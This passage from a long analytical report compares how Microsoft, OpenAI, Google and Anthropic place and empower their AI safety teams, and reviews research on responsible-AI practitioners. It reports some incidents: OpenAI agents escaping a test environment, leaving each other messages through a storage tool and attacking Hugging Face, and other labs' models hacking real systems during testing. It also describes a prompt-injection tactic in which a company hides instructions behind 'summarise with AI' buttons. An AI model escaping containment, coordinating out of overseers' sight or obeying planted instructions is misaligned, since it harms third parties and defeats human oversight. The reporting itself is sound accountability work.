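- the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium
- the model's added benefits outweigh the remaining risk
- Microsoft can deploy it securely and responsibly

The officers must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out what the model can do. This requirement is sensible because a team can make a model look safe by testing it badly.

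The weak point is the phrase "or their delegates". The framework allows the delegate to be Crampton, which would give the policy office a veto over frontier models, or the head of the division that built the model, which would let the builders approve their own work. It also provides for internal audit, board oversight and anonymous reporting by employees, but these are more likely to expose a bad decision than to prevent it.

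The framework is also unfinished. It covers five capabilities but defines risk levels for only three: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft is still working out how to assess loss of control and harmful manipulation, so an executive who wanted to block a model for either reason would have no agreed threshold to cite.

An image generator probably falls outside the framework's main concerns. If so, the release that Microsoft describes in most detail wasn't subject to its clearest veto, and neither were most of the nearly 2,500 others.

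### How incident reports return to each function

After launch, people outside the company find problems that the reviewers missed. Users of Bing Image Creator can report harmful images, and product teams look for patterns in the requests and images that the filters flag. A problem found on either Foundry or Bing can lead to a change in the other.

More serious reports go to Microsoft's security response centre, which received over 11,000 AI submissions in 2025. Microsoft has written response plans for 13 types of incident so that security, product and legal staff know who does what before one happens, and they practise with drills.

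Many of the 600-odd submissions that became full cases didn't need a fix. Besides the 28% that weren't vulnerabilities, Microsoft classified 7.4% as not a safety harm and couldn't reproduce another 4.5%. That leaves about 360 cases, or 60%. The company warns that its data are noisy and show trends better than exact amounts.

Engineers benefit most directly. Microsoft says lessons from these cases led to changes in its safeguards, especially for Copilot products that handle user content. Attackers had begun hiding instructions in audio, images and QR codes, so a filter that read only typed text would no longer be enough. Incidents also give engineers new cases for their repeatable tests.

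Policy staff use incidents to revise the rules and the company's catalogue of risks. That catalogue shares categories with the scale security staff use to rate AI flaws, so a new type of problem can go into both without anyone reclassifying it. After serious incidents involving frontier models, the framework also calls for a review and policy updates.

The route back to research is the least clear. Microsoft says reported issues inform its governance and outside research helps it decide which risks matter, but it gives no example of a customer's complaint that led to a new measure. One of its research findings shows why such a link would be useful. In what its researchers call AI recommendation poisoning, a company hides instructions behind a "summarise with AI" button so that the user's assistant will favour its products later. The user may never notice, so incident reports alone would probably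 not reveal the tactic. Once researchers have described it, security staff know what to look for.

Fairness has the reverse problem, because people are less likely to report it. A security researcher who finds a way to steal data knows where to report it and may want credit, but someone who asks for a picture of a doctor and gets another white man will probably just try again. If Microsoft relied on incident reports to set its priorities, it would hear far more about security flaws than about stereotyping, and stereotyping could stay off the next model's list of risks as well.

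## Where do OpenAI, Google and Anthropic place these teams?

Microsoft's policy office answers to the company's president, so the heads of product divisions can't simply overrule it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic place their teams differently, and all three reorganized them in 2026.

| Company | Where the safety teams sit | Who decides on a release | Main changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Under the vice-president of research and safety | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group. A board committee can delay a release | Merged safety with research in July |
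| Google | Partly in DeepMind and partly in global affairs, which also handles lobbying | Internal governance councils | Announced in August that about 90 people would move to global affairs |
| Anthropic | In research groups, a Safeguards team and the Anthropic Institute | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Dropped its promise to pause alone in February and opened the Institute in March |

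The release column covers the most capable models. Each company handles these under its frontier safety framework, which is its published rules for which safeguards a model needs if it has dangerous capabilities.

A team's place in the organization determines its reporting line, the chain of managers who set its budget and can overrule it. It also affects how early the team learns what the model builders are planning. Improving one often makes the other worse.

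### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the company's safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. She already led OpenAI's alignment work, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Zeff reported on Chen's memo for WIRED and wrote that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, took over as interim head and reports to Glaese.

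Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which, according to the memo, had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* also quotes a statement in which Chen said safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

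A good reason to put safety researchers and the training team under the same manager is that the company can fix problems sooner. If a researcher notices halfway through training that a model has started hiding its mistakes, their shared manager can change the training the same day. A separate safety department would have to persuade the training team's manager, perhaps after the company had spent most of the training budget.

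But the shared boss also has to settle disputes between the two groups. If Jain wants six more weeks of testing, the request goes first to Glaese and then, presumably, to Chen, whose main job is to produce better models. Both may take safety very seriously, but each has a research programme to protect and so can't judge the request impartially.

The change may be smaller than it looked. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research lead once in the previous two years. The company hasn't explained what problems, if any, the arrangement had the first time.

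### Did OpenAI close its Preparedness team?

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to work out whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Under the first version of the company's Preparedness Framework, the team had to test models, forecast risks and combine the results in regular reports to senior staff. It also had to collect proposed safeguards from other groups and run safety drills.

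The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report for The Next Web and added OpenAI's denial the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

In both accounts, senior staff each lead work on a particular subject, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI also mentioned a leader for AI self-improvement and said that all of these leaders report to Jain. The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". According to Constantin, nobody appears to have lost their job.

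The dispute is over whether these people still form a team. The Financial Times described them as senior staff inside existing teams, while OpenAI described them as leaders with a common boss. Both descriptions could fit the same organisation chart. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether the leaders share staff and a budget, which would help clarify the matter.

Who puts the findings together matters more. OpenAI could reasonably answer that Jain does, but Jain also runs the rest of safety systems. In December 2025, the company advertised for a Head of Preparedness. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this person would work within safety systems, set risk thresholds and help decide when a model needs more safeguards. OpenAI filled the post early in 2026, and Engadget noted in July that it was still filled. The August statement named Jain instead, so it is unclear how much of the original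 job remains.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why somebody should combine the findings. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The danger depended both on whether the models could find a way out, which a cyber specialist might have studied, and on whether they would try, which an alignment researcher might have studied. Either specialist working alone could have underestimated it.

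### OpenAI's earlier closures

OpenAI has broken up safety-related teams before:

| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for human-level AI | Its leader, Miles Brundage, left, and OpenAI redistributed the staff |
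| February 2026 | Mission Alignment, which worked on keeping AI safe and consistent with human values | OpenAI reassigned the members and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" |

When Leike left OpenAI, he said publicly that safety had lost out to product launches (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI remained.

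Kokotajlo is a critic who no longer worked there, so the count is an estimate. But even if it is off by several people, the group lost a large share of its staff in a few months.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. When Brundage left, economic research moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, according to Fortune (2024), though Brundage didn't say where the other staff would go. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the Mission Alignment staff also received other roles. Some of them may have had more influence in their new teams than in the small group they left.

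Long-term questions are easy to postpone. A researcher who moves from studying AI that may exist in three years to a team that is releasing a model next month will probably spend most of their time on that model, and the earlier project can stop without anyone cancelling it.

The departures of 2026 are harder to interpret. Achiam left in July, the same week as Heidecke's announcement. Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, also left that month, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among the departures, and quotes a source who called the changes an overdue removal of weak leaders. Without knowing why each person left, outsiders can't treat the number of departures as a judgment on OpenAI's approach to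 safety.

### Who can stop an OpenAI release?

The July merger didn't change the formal decision process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone they designate, which allows as much discretion over who decides as Microsoft's phrase "or their delegates".

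The group works from two reports, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it judges the remaining risk and then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU, and this document is still based on the Preparedness Framework.

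The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a major release until the company resolves a safety concern, according to OpenAI (2025). This is a clearer veto than any Microsoft gives its own board committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in September 2024, when chief executive Sam Altman left it.

The committee still depends on the evidence it receives, much of which staff in the research organisation now produce. Because it meets only occasionally, it can't easily tell whether somebody softened a conclusion in an earlier draft. It could commission its own outside tests, but those take time, and release cycles are getting shorter, according to Chen's memo.

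A veto over releases also comes too late to prevent some accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by models that were still in testing. OpenAI has rules for this stage. It rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cyber risk, which requires protection against misbehaviour when the company uses a model heavily for its own research. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), several experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented that protection.

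Afterwards, OpenAI paused some model work and delayed its next model, Astra, which it has since released. So leadership will stop work after a serious incident, but it is less clear whether anyone below leadership can stop a risky experiment before it causes one.

### Google moves its testers to global affairs

By contrast, Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team into global affairs, its lobbying and public policy organisation, according to an internal email reported by Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal in August 2026. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganisation.

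The team of about 90 people writes policy, tests whether Google's models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. This work is largely research and testing, in the terms used for Microsoft, so a lobbying division is a strange place for it.

Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which recounts Woo's story. Some asked to join research groups that would stay in DeepMind, but managers refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that staff worried about spotting threats in new models.

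After the move, the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources, and other safety teams, covering model behaviour, privacy and security, will stay in DeepMind, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*. That article is an automated summary, so the details may not be exact. If they are right, Google has split its safety work between two organisations rather than moving all of it out of DeepMind.

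Access to computing solves only part of the problem. With enough chips and a copy of the model, a tester in any of the company's offices can check whether it helps people make nerve agents. But a researcher studying emotional dependence needs to know months before the Gemini app gets a warmer voice or a longer memory, and people usually learn about such plans in meetings and from colleagues who sit nearby.

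Google made this argument itself in 2024, when it moved responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as Google's *Building for our AI future* put it. The company may have since learned something that changed its mind. If so, it would be useful to know what, because the models have become more capable and the case for keeping these teams close to model development seems stronger now than in 2024.

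Something similar happened to an older Google team, Responsible Innovation, which ran the reviews under Google's AI Principles. It joined global affairs in 2022, and some staff feared that protecting Google would take priority there. Early in 2024, Google split the team of roughly 30 people, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED report. About 10% of them, or roughly three people, stayed in the original team, and the other 90% moved to trust and safety, another part of global affairs that fights abuse of Google's services.

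### The case for Google's move

The best argument for the move comes from another change that August, when Demis Hassabis gave up running DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to chief executive Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis write in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

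A testing team inside DeepMind would therefore answer to an executive who has to build Gemini and get people to use it. Pichai's message to staff also said the company had to keep moving fast. The testers' managers in global affairs have no launch date to meet, so they may find it easier to report that a model isn't ready.

However, moving the team under those managers replaces some of the pressure to ship products with pressure to protect the company's position with governments. Suppose the team finds that long conversations with Gemini make some teenagers lonelier while colleagues are lobbying against a law on AI companions. The head of global affairs would have an obvious reason to keep the finding quiet or ask for another study.

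Some of this mixing existed before the August move. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a profile of a DeepMind vice-president, says Lue oversees legal, public-policy and frontier-safety governance teams. A lawyer responsible for both lobbying and safety rules faces much the same conflict inside DeepMind as in global affairs. The August move put testers and researchers in that position too. They have more to lose from it than a lawyer, whom people expect to defend the company, because their measurements are supposed to be neutral.

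*Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee's account, shows how a policy organisation can delay a proposal. The employee sent Hassabis a proposal about military uses of AI. He passed it to senior policy staff, and it made no progress until Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. This is one side of the story, from somebody who resigned in protest. The staff may have read the proposal and disagreed with it, but an employee who can't get an answer can't tell whether a proposal was rejected or ignored.

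### Who decides at Google?

Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Testers run "early warning evaluations" meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. In its report to the OECD, Google says it may add other tests where it needs to better understand what a model can do, and may bring in outside evaluators with relevant expertise.

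The alert has to come early enough to leave a safety buffer, so testers need to know how fast a model is improving. Distance from the Gemini teams could do the most damage here, because testers might not hear about changes to the model. Suppose they estimate that a model is six months from a dangerous level, and the developers then give it better tools. It could now be two months away, but the testers won't shorten their estimate unless somebody tells them about the tools.

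Under the framework, when a model reaches an alert level, the plan for dealing with it goes to a governance body. Google has named three candidates: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council in trust and safety. A council can include people from several parts of the company, which makes it harder for one executive to approve a model without proper scrutiny. But a council can also leave outsiders unsure whom to hold responsible.

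DeepMind has named Helen King, its head of responsibility, and Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, as the two chairs of its Responsibility and Safety Council. If both still chair it after the move, one may now work outside the division whose models the council reviews. That could make the council more independent, provided it keeps its authority over DeepMind's launches. If it can only advise, the testers will have lost access without gaining much in return.

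The leadership change adds to the uncertainty. Hassabis had long been the person in DeepMind best placed to hold back a model on safety grounds. He still advises on models but can no longer order a delay on his own. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind* (2026) describes employees in London wondering whether he would keep any real influence and whether power was moving to Google's headquarters in California.

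### Anthropic spreads the work out

Anthropic divides this work among several teams and has no single department that corresponds to Microsoft's policy office or OpenAI's safety systems. Its alignment researchers study whether models behave as intended, and its interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside them. A societal-impacts group studies how people use Claude. The Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and the Safeguards team deals with misuse.

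Anthropic's Safeguards team combines policy and engineering. Anthropic said in 2025 that the team writes the rules for using Claude, advises on training, tests models before launch, runs classifiers and investigates abuse. To decide how Claude should respond to people talking about self-harm, the team consulted ThroughLine, an organisation specialising in online crisis support, and used what it learned to influence Claude's training.

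At Microsoft, a rule like that would pass between offices. In a combined team, the person writing the rule can ask a colleague whether a classifier could enforce it. But the same team can also quietly narrow the rule when the classifier proves difficult, and someone outside the team would have to notice the change for it to be caught.

In March 2026, Anthropic combined the Frontier Red Team, the societal-impacts group and its economic researchers into the Anthropic Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder who previously ran the company's policy work, leads it. Its main job is to study the effects of powerful AI and tell the public what the company learns.

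Anthropic's red team was already organizationally separate from the people who train Claude. Fortune reported in September 2025 that it was in the policy division, under Clark. So Anthropic had long used a version of the arrangement that alarmed Google's staff. It may work better at Anthropic because the company is much smaller and Clark, as a co-founder, can get a meeting with anyone. The alignment and interpretability groups have also remained on the research side.

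A public role gives the Institute a reason to publish, which is valuable when other companies are restricting what their researchers can say. But it also brings a different bias, toward findings that serve Anthropic's interests. A finding that Claude could help with a cyberattack is alarming, but it is also good publicity for a company that sells capable models and argues for regulation. A finding that Claude gives worse advice to poorer users would embarrass Anthropic without helping its case for regulation. Readers can judge the bias by whether the Institute publishes the second kind of finding as readily as the first.

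### The Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for ensuring that the company follows its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer and the chief executive decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Employees can report possible breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024. Unlike a junior compliance officer, he has the standing to be heard and the knowledge to tell when a test is weak. But as chief science officer, he also has a large stake in the models' success. Anthropic has made one person responsible for both safety and research, much as OpenAI did with Glaese.

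If Kaplan and chief executive Dario Amodei agree on a release, nobody below the board can overrule them. Anthropic has an unusual check above them, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. This makes the board less dependent on investors, but replacing directors is a slow way to object to an imminent release.

The company has lost safety staff as well. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covers a week in February when researchers who worked on guardrails resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings. One was Mrinank Sharma, the lead author of the 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma wrote in a letter that it was hard to let values govern actions under pressure, but gave few details, so the letter is better evidence of the mood than of any failure of the structure.

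### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to stop training or deploying a model if its safeguards weren't ready for what the model could do. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals.

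The company argued that if it stopped while less careful competitors carried on, they would take the lead and the world could end up less safe. This argument is serious, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which a company competing with them is poorly placed to judge.

The rewrite also weakened the officer's position. An officer who found that a safeguard was missing could once cite a rule requiring the company to stop. Under the new policy, the officer may also have to argue that stopping would do some good given what competitors are doing, which is much harder to prove. Google's reviewers similarly lost rules they could cite when the company removed its list of banned uses.

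On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision. The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, along with people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

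Amodei's late-November essay gives Anthropic's position on slowing AI development. He opposes a general pause but wants laws that would set the pace for all frontier developers and let governments block risky training. Besides holding back new models until its misuse classifiers improve, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

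These steps show that Anthropic's executives can still slow down without a rule that forces them to. But the critics complained about commitment, and a voluntary delay doesn't resolve that complaint, because the people who chose the delay can also end it. Both sides could be right, since Anthropic may be more cautious than its competitors and still be taking risks that it would call unacceptable if it weren't in a race.

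### Does working beside the builders give earlier warning?

The argument for placing safety staff close to research is mainly about time. If a team hears about a new capability N weeks before launch, needs T weeks to test it and F weeks to fix what it finds, then:

spare time = N − (T + F)

Suppose testing takes three weeks and fixing takes five. A team that hears about the capability 12 weeks before launch has four weeks to spare, but with only two weeks' notice it is six weeks short, and the developer has to delay the release or skip part of the work. Shorter release cycles reduce the notice teams get, which is a good reason for OpenAI to want its safety staff involved early.

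OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the week of the merger and disclosed that the model showed more worrying misbehaviour than earlier ones. Early access had let its testers find the problem before launch, but that didn't delay the release. Going ahead may have been justified if the behaviour was manageable.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case for the argument. OpenAI disclosed at Black Hat, a security conference, that its agents had turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software, into an improvised message board. The agents later reached the internet through a flaw in the same tool that was not publicly known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a later technical report in which OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

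The signals came weeks before the attack, so some of them probably predate the merger and don't count for or against Glaese's new organisation. But the evidence was in OpenAI's own systems, so no outside team could have had better access to it. OpenAI seems to have lacked somebody who recognised that agents leaving each other messages was a reason to stop the test and had the authority to stop it.

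A team further away might have missed the messages altogether. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing before release. The three companies that had incidents organise their teams differently, so structure can't be the whole explanation, and there are far too few cases to rank the structures.

### Does distance give independence?

All of these teams work for companies that want to sell AI, but they differ in which parts of the company they are independent of. Google's testers are now further from the staff who ship Gemini and closer to the company's lobbyists. OpenAI's testers are separate from its lobbyists but report to the people who build its models. Anthropic's Institute is separate from model training but has a public advocacy role.

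Even so, access and independence do different jobs, and a simple calculation shows why neither is enough. The chance that a company deals with a risk is roughly:

P = d × r × a

Here d is the chance that the team detects the risk, r is the chance that a detected risk is reported to the decision-makers without anyone playing it down, and a is the chance that they then act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team inside research detects 80% of serious risks and 60% of those are fully reported to the decision-makers. A team in another division detects 50%, and 90% of those are fully reported. If the decision-makers act on every risk that is fully reported, they will act on 48% of serious risks with the first team and 45% with the second.

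Nobody knows the real values, so the difference is too small to matter. Each arrangement gains most from raising its lower number. If the team in research could raise r from 60% to 80%, its total would rise to 64%, while raising d from 80% to 90% would take it only to 54%. If executives acted on only half of what they hear, all these totals would halve, wherever the team is placed.

The formula doesn't account for people who may stop looking for problems because they expect managers to ignore them. Independence can also reduce access, even when the formal rules haven't changed, because developers who see safety staff as outsiders may stop telling them things. Google's staff seem to have feared something like this.

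Companies can reduce the trade-off between access and independence. A team's access depends largely on what its staff can see and which meetings they attend, while its independence depends on who sets their pay and who can overrule them. Company auditors, for example, often work inside the departments they examine but report to a committee of the board. An AI developer could similarly seat its testers beside the model builders but give somebody else the power to promote or dismiss them.

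OpenAI could let Jain take an objection straight to the board's safety committee without approval from Glaese or Chen. Google could give its responsibility team a written right to see models during training and to hear about planned features by a fixed date. Anthropic could appoint a scaling officer who doesn't also run its science. Each change would have a drawback. Jain's colleagues might share less with someone who can bypass them, Google's developers would have more paperwork, and Anthropic's new officer would know less about the models than Kaplan does.

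## What goes wrong in practice, and what have studies of practitioners found?

There seems to be no published test of whether safety staff do better work beside the model builders or further away. But researchers have spent years asking people in these jobs what gets in their way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 of these studies.

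They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched four computer-science databases and several covering other fields, and followed citations until they stopped finding relevant papers. They included peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that reported evidence from people who work on AI in industry. They excluded papers that only introduced a new fairness tool or interviewed only academics or government developers.

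Interviews are the most common method, used in 106 of the papers with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appear in 28 papers and workshops in 26. The review gives the share of papers with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, without explaining the difference. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia, so the evidence is mostly Western whichever figure is right.

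Five of the nine people who wrote the review, including Hanna Wallach, work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for inclusion. They know the field well, but they were partly reviewing their own work. Their conclusions don't flatter employers, which is mildly reassuring.

The most encouraging finding is that responsible-AI roles have become more formal. In studies from before about 2022, the work often depended on a few enthusiasts who tested for bias when they had time. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialised jobs and regular procedures, and some staff now have performance targets that include documentation.

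Incentives have improved much less. More than 120 of the papers report that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than building and launching products. Companies also seem to have created responsible-AI jobs faster than they have given the people in them authority. Internal review boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear power to make decisions.

The figure of 120 should be treated with some caution because it counts papers, not companies, and researchers in this field tend to recruit people who care about responsible AI. Interviewees in any department are also unlikely to say that they have more money and staff than they need.

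The biggest gap in the review is its coverage of frontier developers. Most of the studies cover older kinds of AI, such as models that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers have also paid less attention to product managers, lawyers and executives, who make many of the decisions that responsible-AI staff complain about.

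### Jobs that depend on persuasion

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven volunteered their time, and 14 worked on their projects alone. Most described employers that acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. Some had learned to use that pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem.

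The interviewees also described things that helped, such as a way to raise problems with management, rewards for the work, and roles inside product groups. Rakova and colleagues then presented early results at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups said that somebody must be able to veto a system, and that nobody should be able to overrule the veto for other reasons. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto isn't surprising.

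Later studies suggest that fewer companies now rely on volunteers, which fits Microsoft's move from volunteers to formal roles in 2019. But practitioners still complain about incentives.

Schiff, Rakova and colleagues address the division of labour most directly. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), they argue that separating technical from non-technical staff hurts both groups. A policy team that doesn't understand a system may ban it when engineers could easily have fixed it, or approve it without noticing its risks. Engineers who never hear the policy discussion don't learn how their colleagues weigh profit against harm, so they can't design with that in mind. Schiff and colleagues want mixed teams whose members learn each other's language.

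This is a conceptual paper with no sample, but later interviews support part of it. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2021 to 2024 in which product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to turn their goals into instructions for developers, while engineers had trouble explaining test results to everyone else. These studies confirm that the two groups struggle to communicate, but they don't show that mixed teams produce safer products. A mixed team is also less independent of the launch schedule.

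Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job advertisements from March 2020 to March 2022 to see what employers were asking for, and interviewed 14 people in such jobs.

| Occupation | Advertisements | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | 2 |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | 3 |
| Data scientist | 10 | 0 |
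| Engineer | 8 | 0 |
| Manager | 7 | 5 |
| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 |
| Director | 4 | 2 |

The remaining eight advertisements and one interview appear to involve newer kinds of job. Researchers outnumber engineers and data scientists by about two to one in the advertisements, but companies may not have employed them in that proportion, because engineers with ordinary job titles may do much of the work.

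Employers asked for communication skills in nearly every role except engineering, where only a few advertisements mentioned them. This is odd, because engineers have to tell the policy office which rules will work. Rismani and Moon interviewed no engineers or data scientists, so they couldn't check whether those jobs involved more explaining than the advertisements implied.

Persuasion is most of the job for many ethics staff. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on AI ethics or responsible AI. Product teams were usually friendly and often said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff couldn't order a change, so the result depended on whom they knew and how well they argued. One interviewee found out which members of a product team had the most influence before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. Another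 avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

These tactics can work, but they make protection uneven. Ethics staff spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't, even though teams that refuse advice may well need it most. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

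Speaking up is also personally risky. One interviewee left a company after realising that, if a serious problem appeared just before a launch, he would have to report it with no protection. Interviewees said that people from marginalised groups felt this pressure more, partly because they were often the most committed to the work.

### Rules that engineers can't apply

Engineers often respond to a rule about fairness by asking for a number. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had recommended fairness software to engineers, and often had no answer when they asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?"

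The difficulty is that a word like "fair" can describe several measurements that conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A hiring tool selects every qualified applicant and nobody else. It satisfies a measure called equal opportunity, because it selects the same share of qualified people from each group. But it selects women at only half the rate of men, so it fails a common test for disparate impact:

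selection rate for women / selection rate for men ≥ 0.8

To pass, the tool would have to select 18 unqualified women or reject 23 qualified men. An engineer can calculate this in minutes, but somebody else has to decide which measure the company cares about. That person might also ask why fewer of the women count as qualified, since the definition of "qualified" could be unfair.

When nobody decides how to handle fairness, engineers improvise. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which people ran every measure in a fairness toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that a model was fair. Others deleted the column recording applicants' sex. Deleting the column seldom removes the unfairness, because a model can often infer sex from details such as career breaks. It also makes unfairness harder to measure.

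More than 100 of the 161 papers report that rules, guidelines or tools were too abstract or poorly suited to the work. Microsoft heard the same complaint from the teams that piloted its first Responsible AI Standard.

Clearer rules may not be enough, though. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a project at one technology company to improve checklists, templates and audits. The researchers observed meetings, held informal conversations and conducted five formal interviews. They concluded that the bigger problem was getting developers to engage with the process at all. A better template won't help if developers think the rules don't apply to their model. The study covers a single company, so it can't show how common this attitude is.

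### Research that product teams don't use

Researchers are often judged on whether their results interest other researchers, and product managers on whether they bring in more customers or clicks. One person told Rakova and colleagues that a problem specific to a product may not have enough "research merit", and that private data can make the work impossible to publish.

A researcher who wants to publish has a reason to study a general problem on public data. Even if the paper is excellent, the product team still doesn't know whether its customer-service bot treats people fairly. Staff may then measure something easier or write their own test, as many of the evaluators Harvey and colleagues interviewed had done.

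Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of fairness software such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, but Deng and colleagues find that companies have used and adapted it more since 2023. Greater use has also created more chances for misuse. In a 2020 study, data scientists put too much trust in charts meant to explain a model and found reasons to accept suspicious behaviour. Studies from 2023 to 2025 report similar mistakes.

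Designing tools with the people who will use them is a promising answer. Farsight, which researchers developed with ten AI practitioners, helps developers think about possible harms while they are prototyping. But only 19 of the 161 papers proposed a new tool or process for a particular product, industry or stage of development. Research funders and reviewers could change this by giving more credit for methods that product teams still use a year later.

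### Reviewers who arrive too late

If a reviewer finds that a product's training data are biased before the model is trained, the team can collect better data. Two weeks before launch, the team can realistically only add a filter, warn users or delay the launch, which managers may already have promised to investors.

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed said that product teams often consulted them only when launch was close. One recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." The teams weren't hostile, and another interviewee thought early involvement would have prevented much of the irritation. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined during the design stage.

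Product managers have little reason to invite ethics staff early unless the company requires it. An early review takes time and may create more work, while its benefit is that a problem never happens. Some ethics staff also had to ask a product team to pay for new data out of its own budget, which is hard to ask of a team that didn't want the review.

Late reviews tend to result in small changes to a product, without anyone questioning its basic design. Several interviewees mentioned cases where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all, but that argument is very hard to win after a team has built the feature.

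Papers from 2024 and 2025 in the review confirm the shortage of time, describing deadlines that allowed only superficial tests for bias. Other recent studies show some progress, with teams considering fairness when they first define a problem. But companies still usually consult users only after settling the main features.

### Problems that belong to nobody

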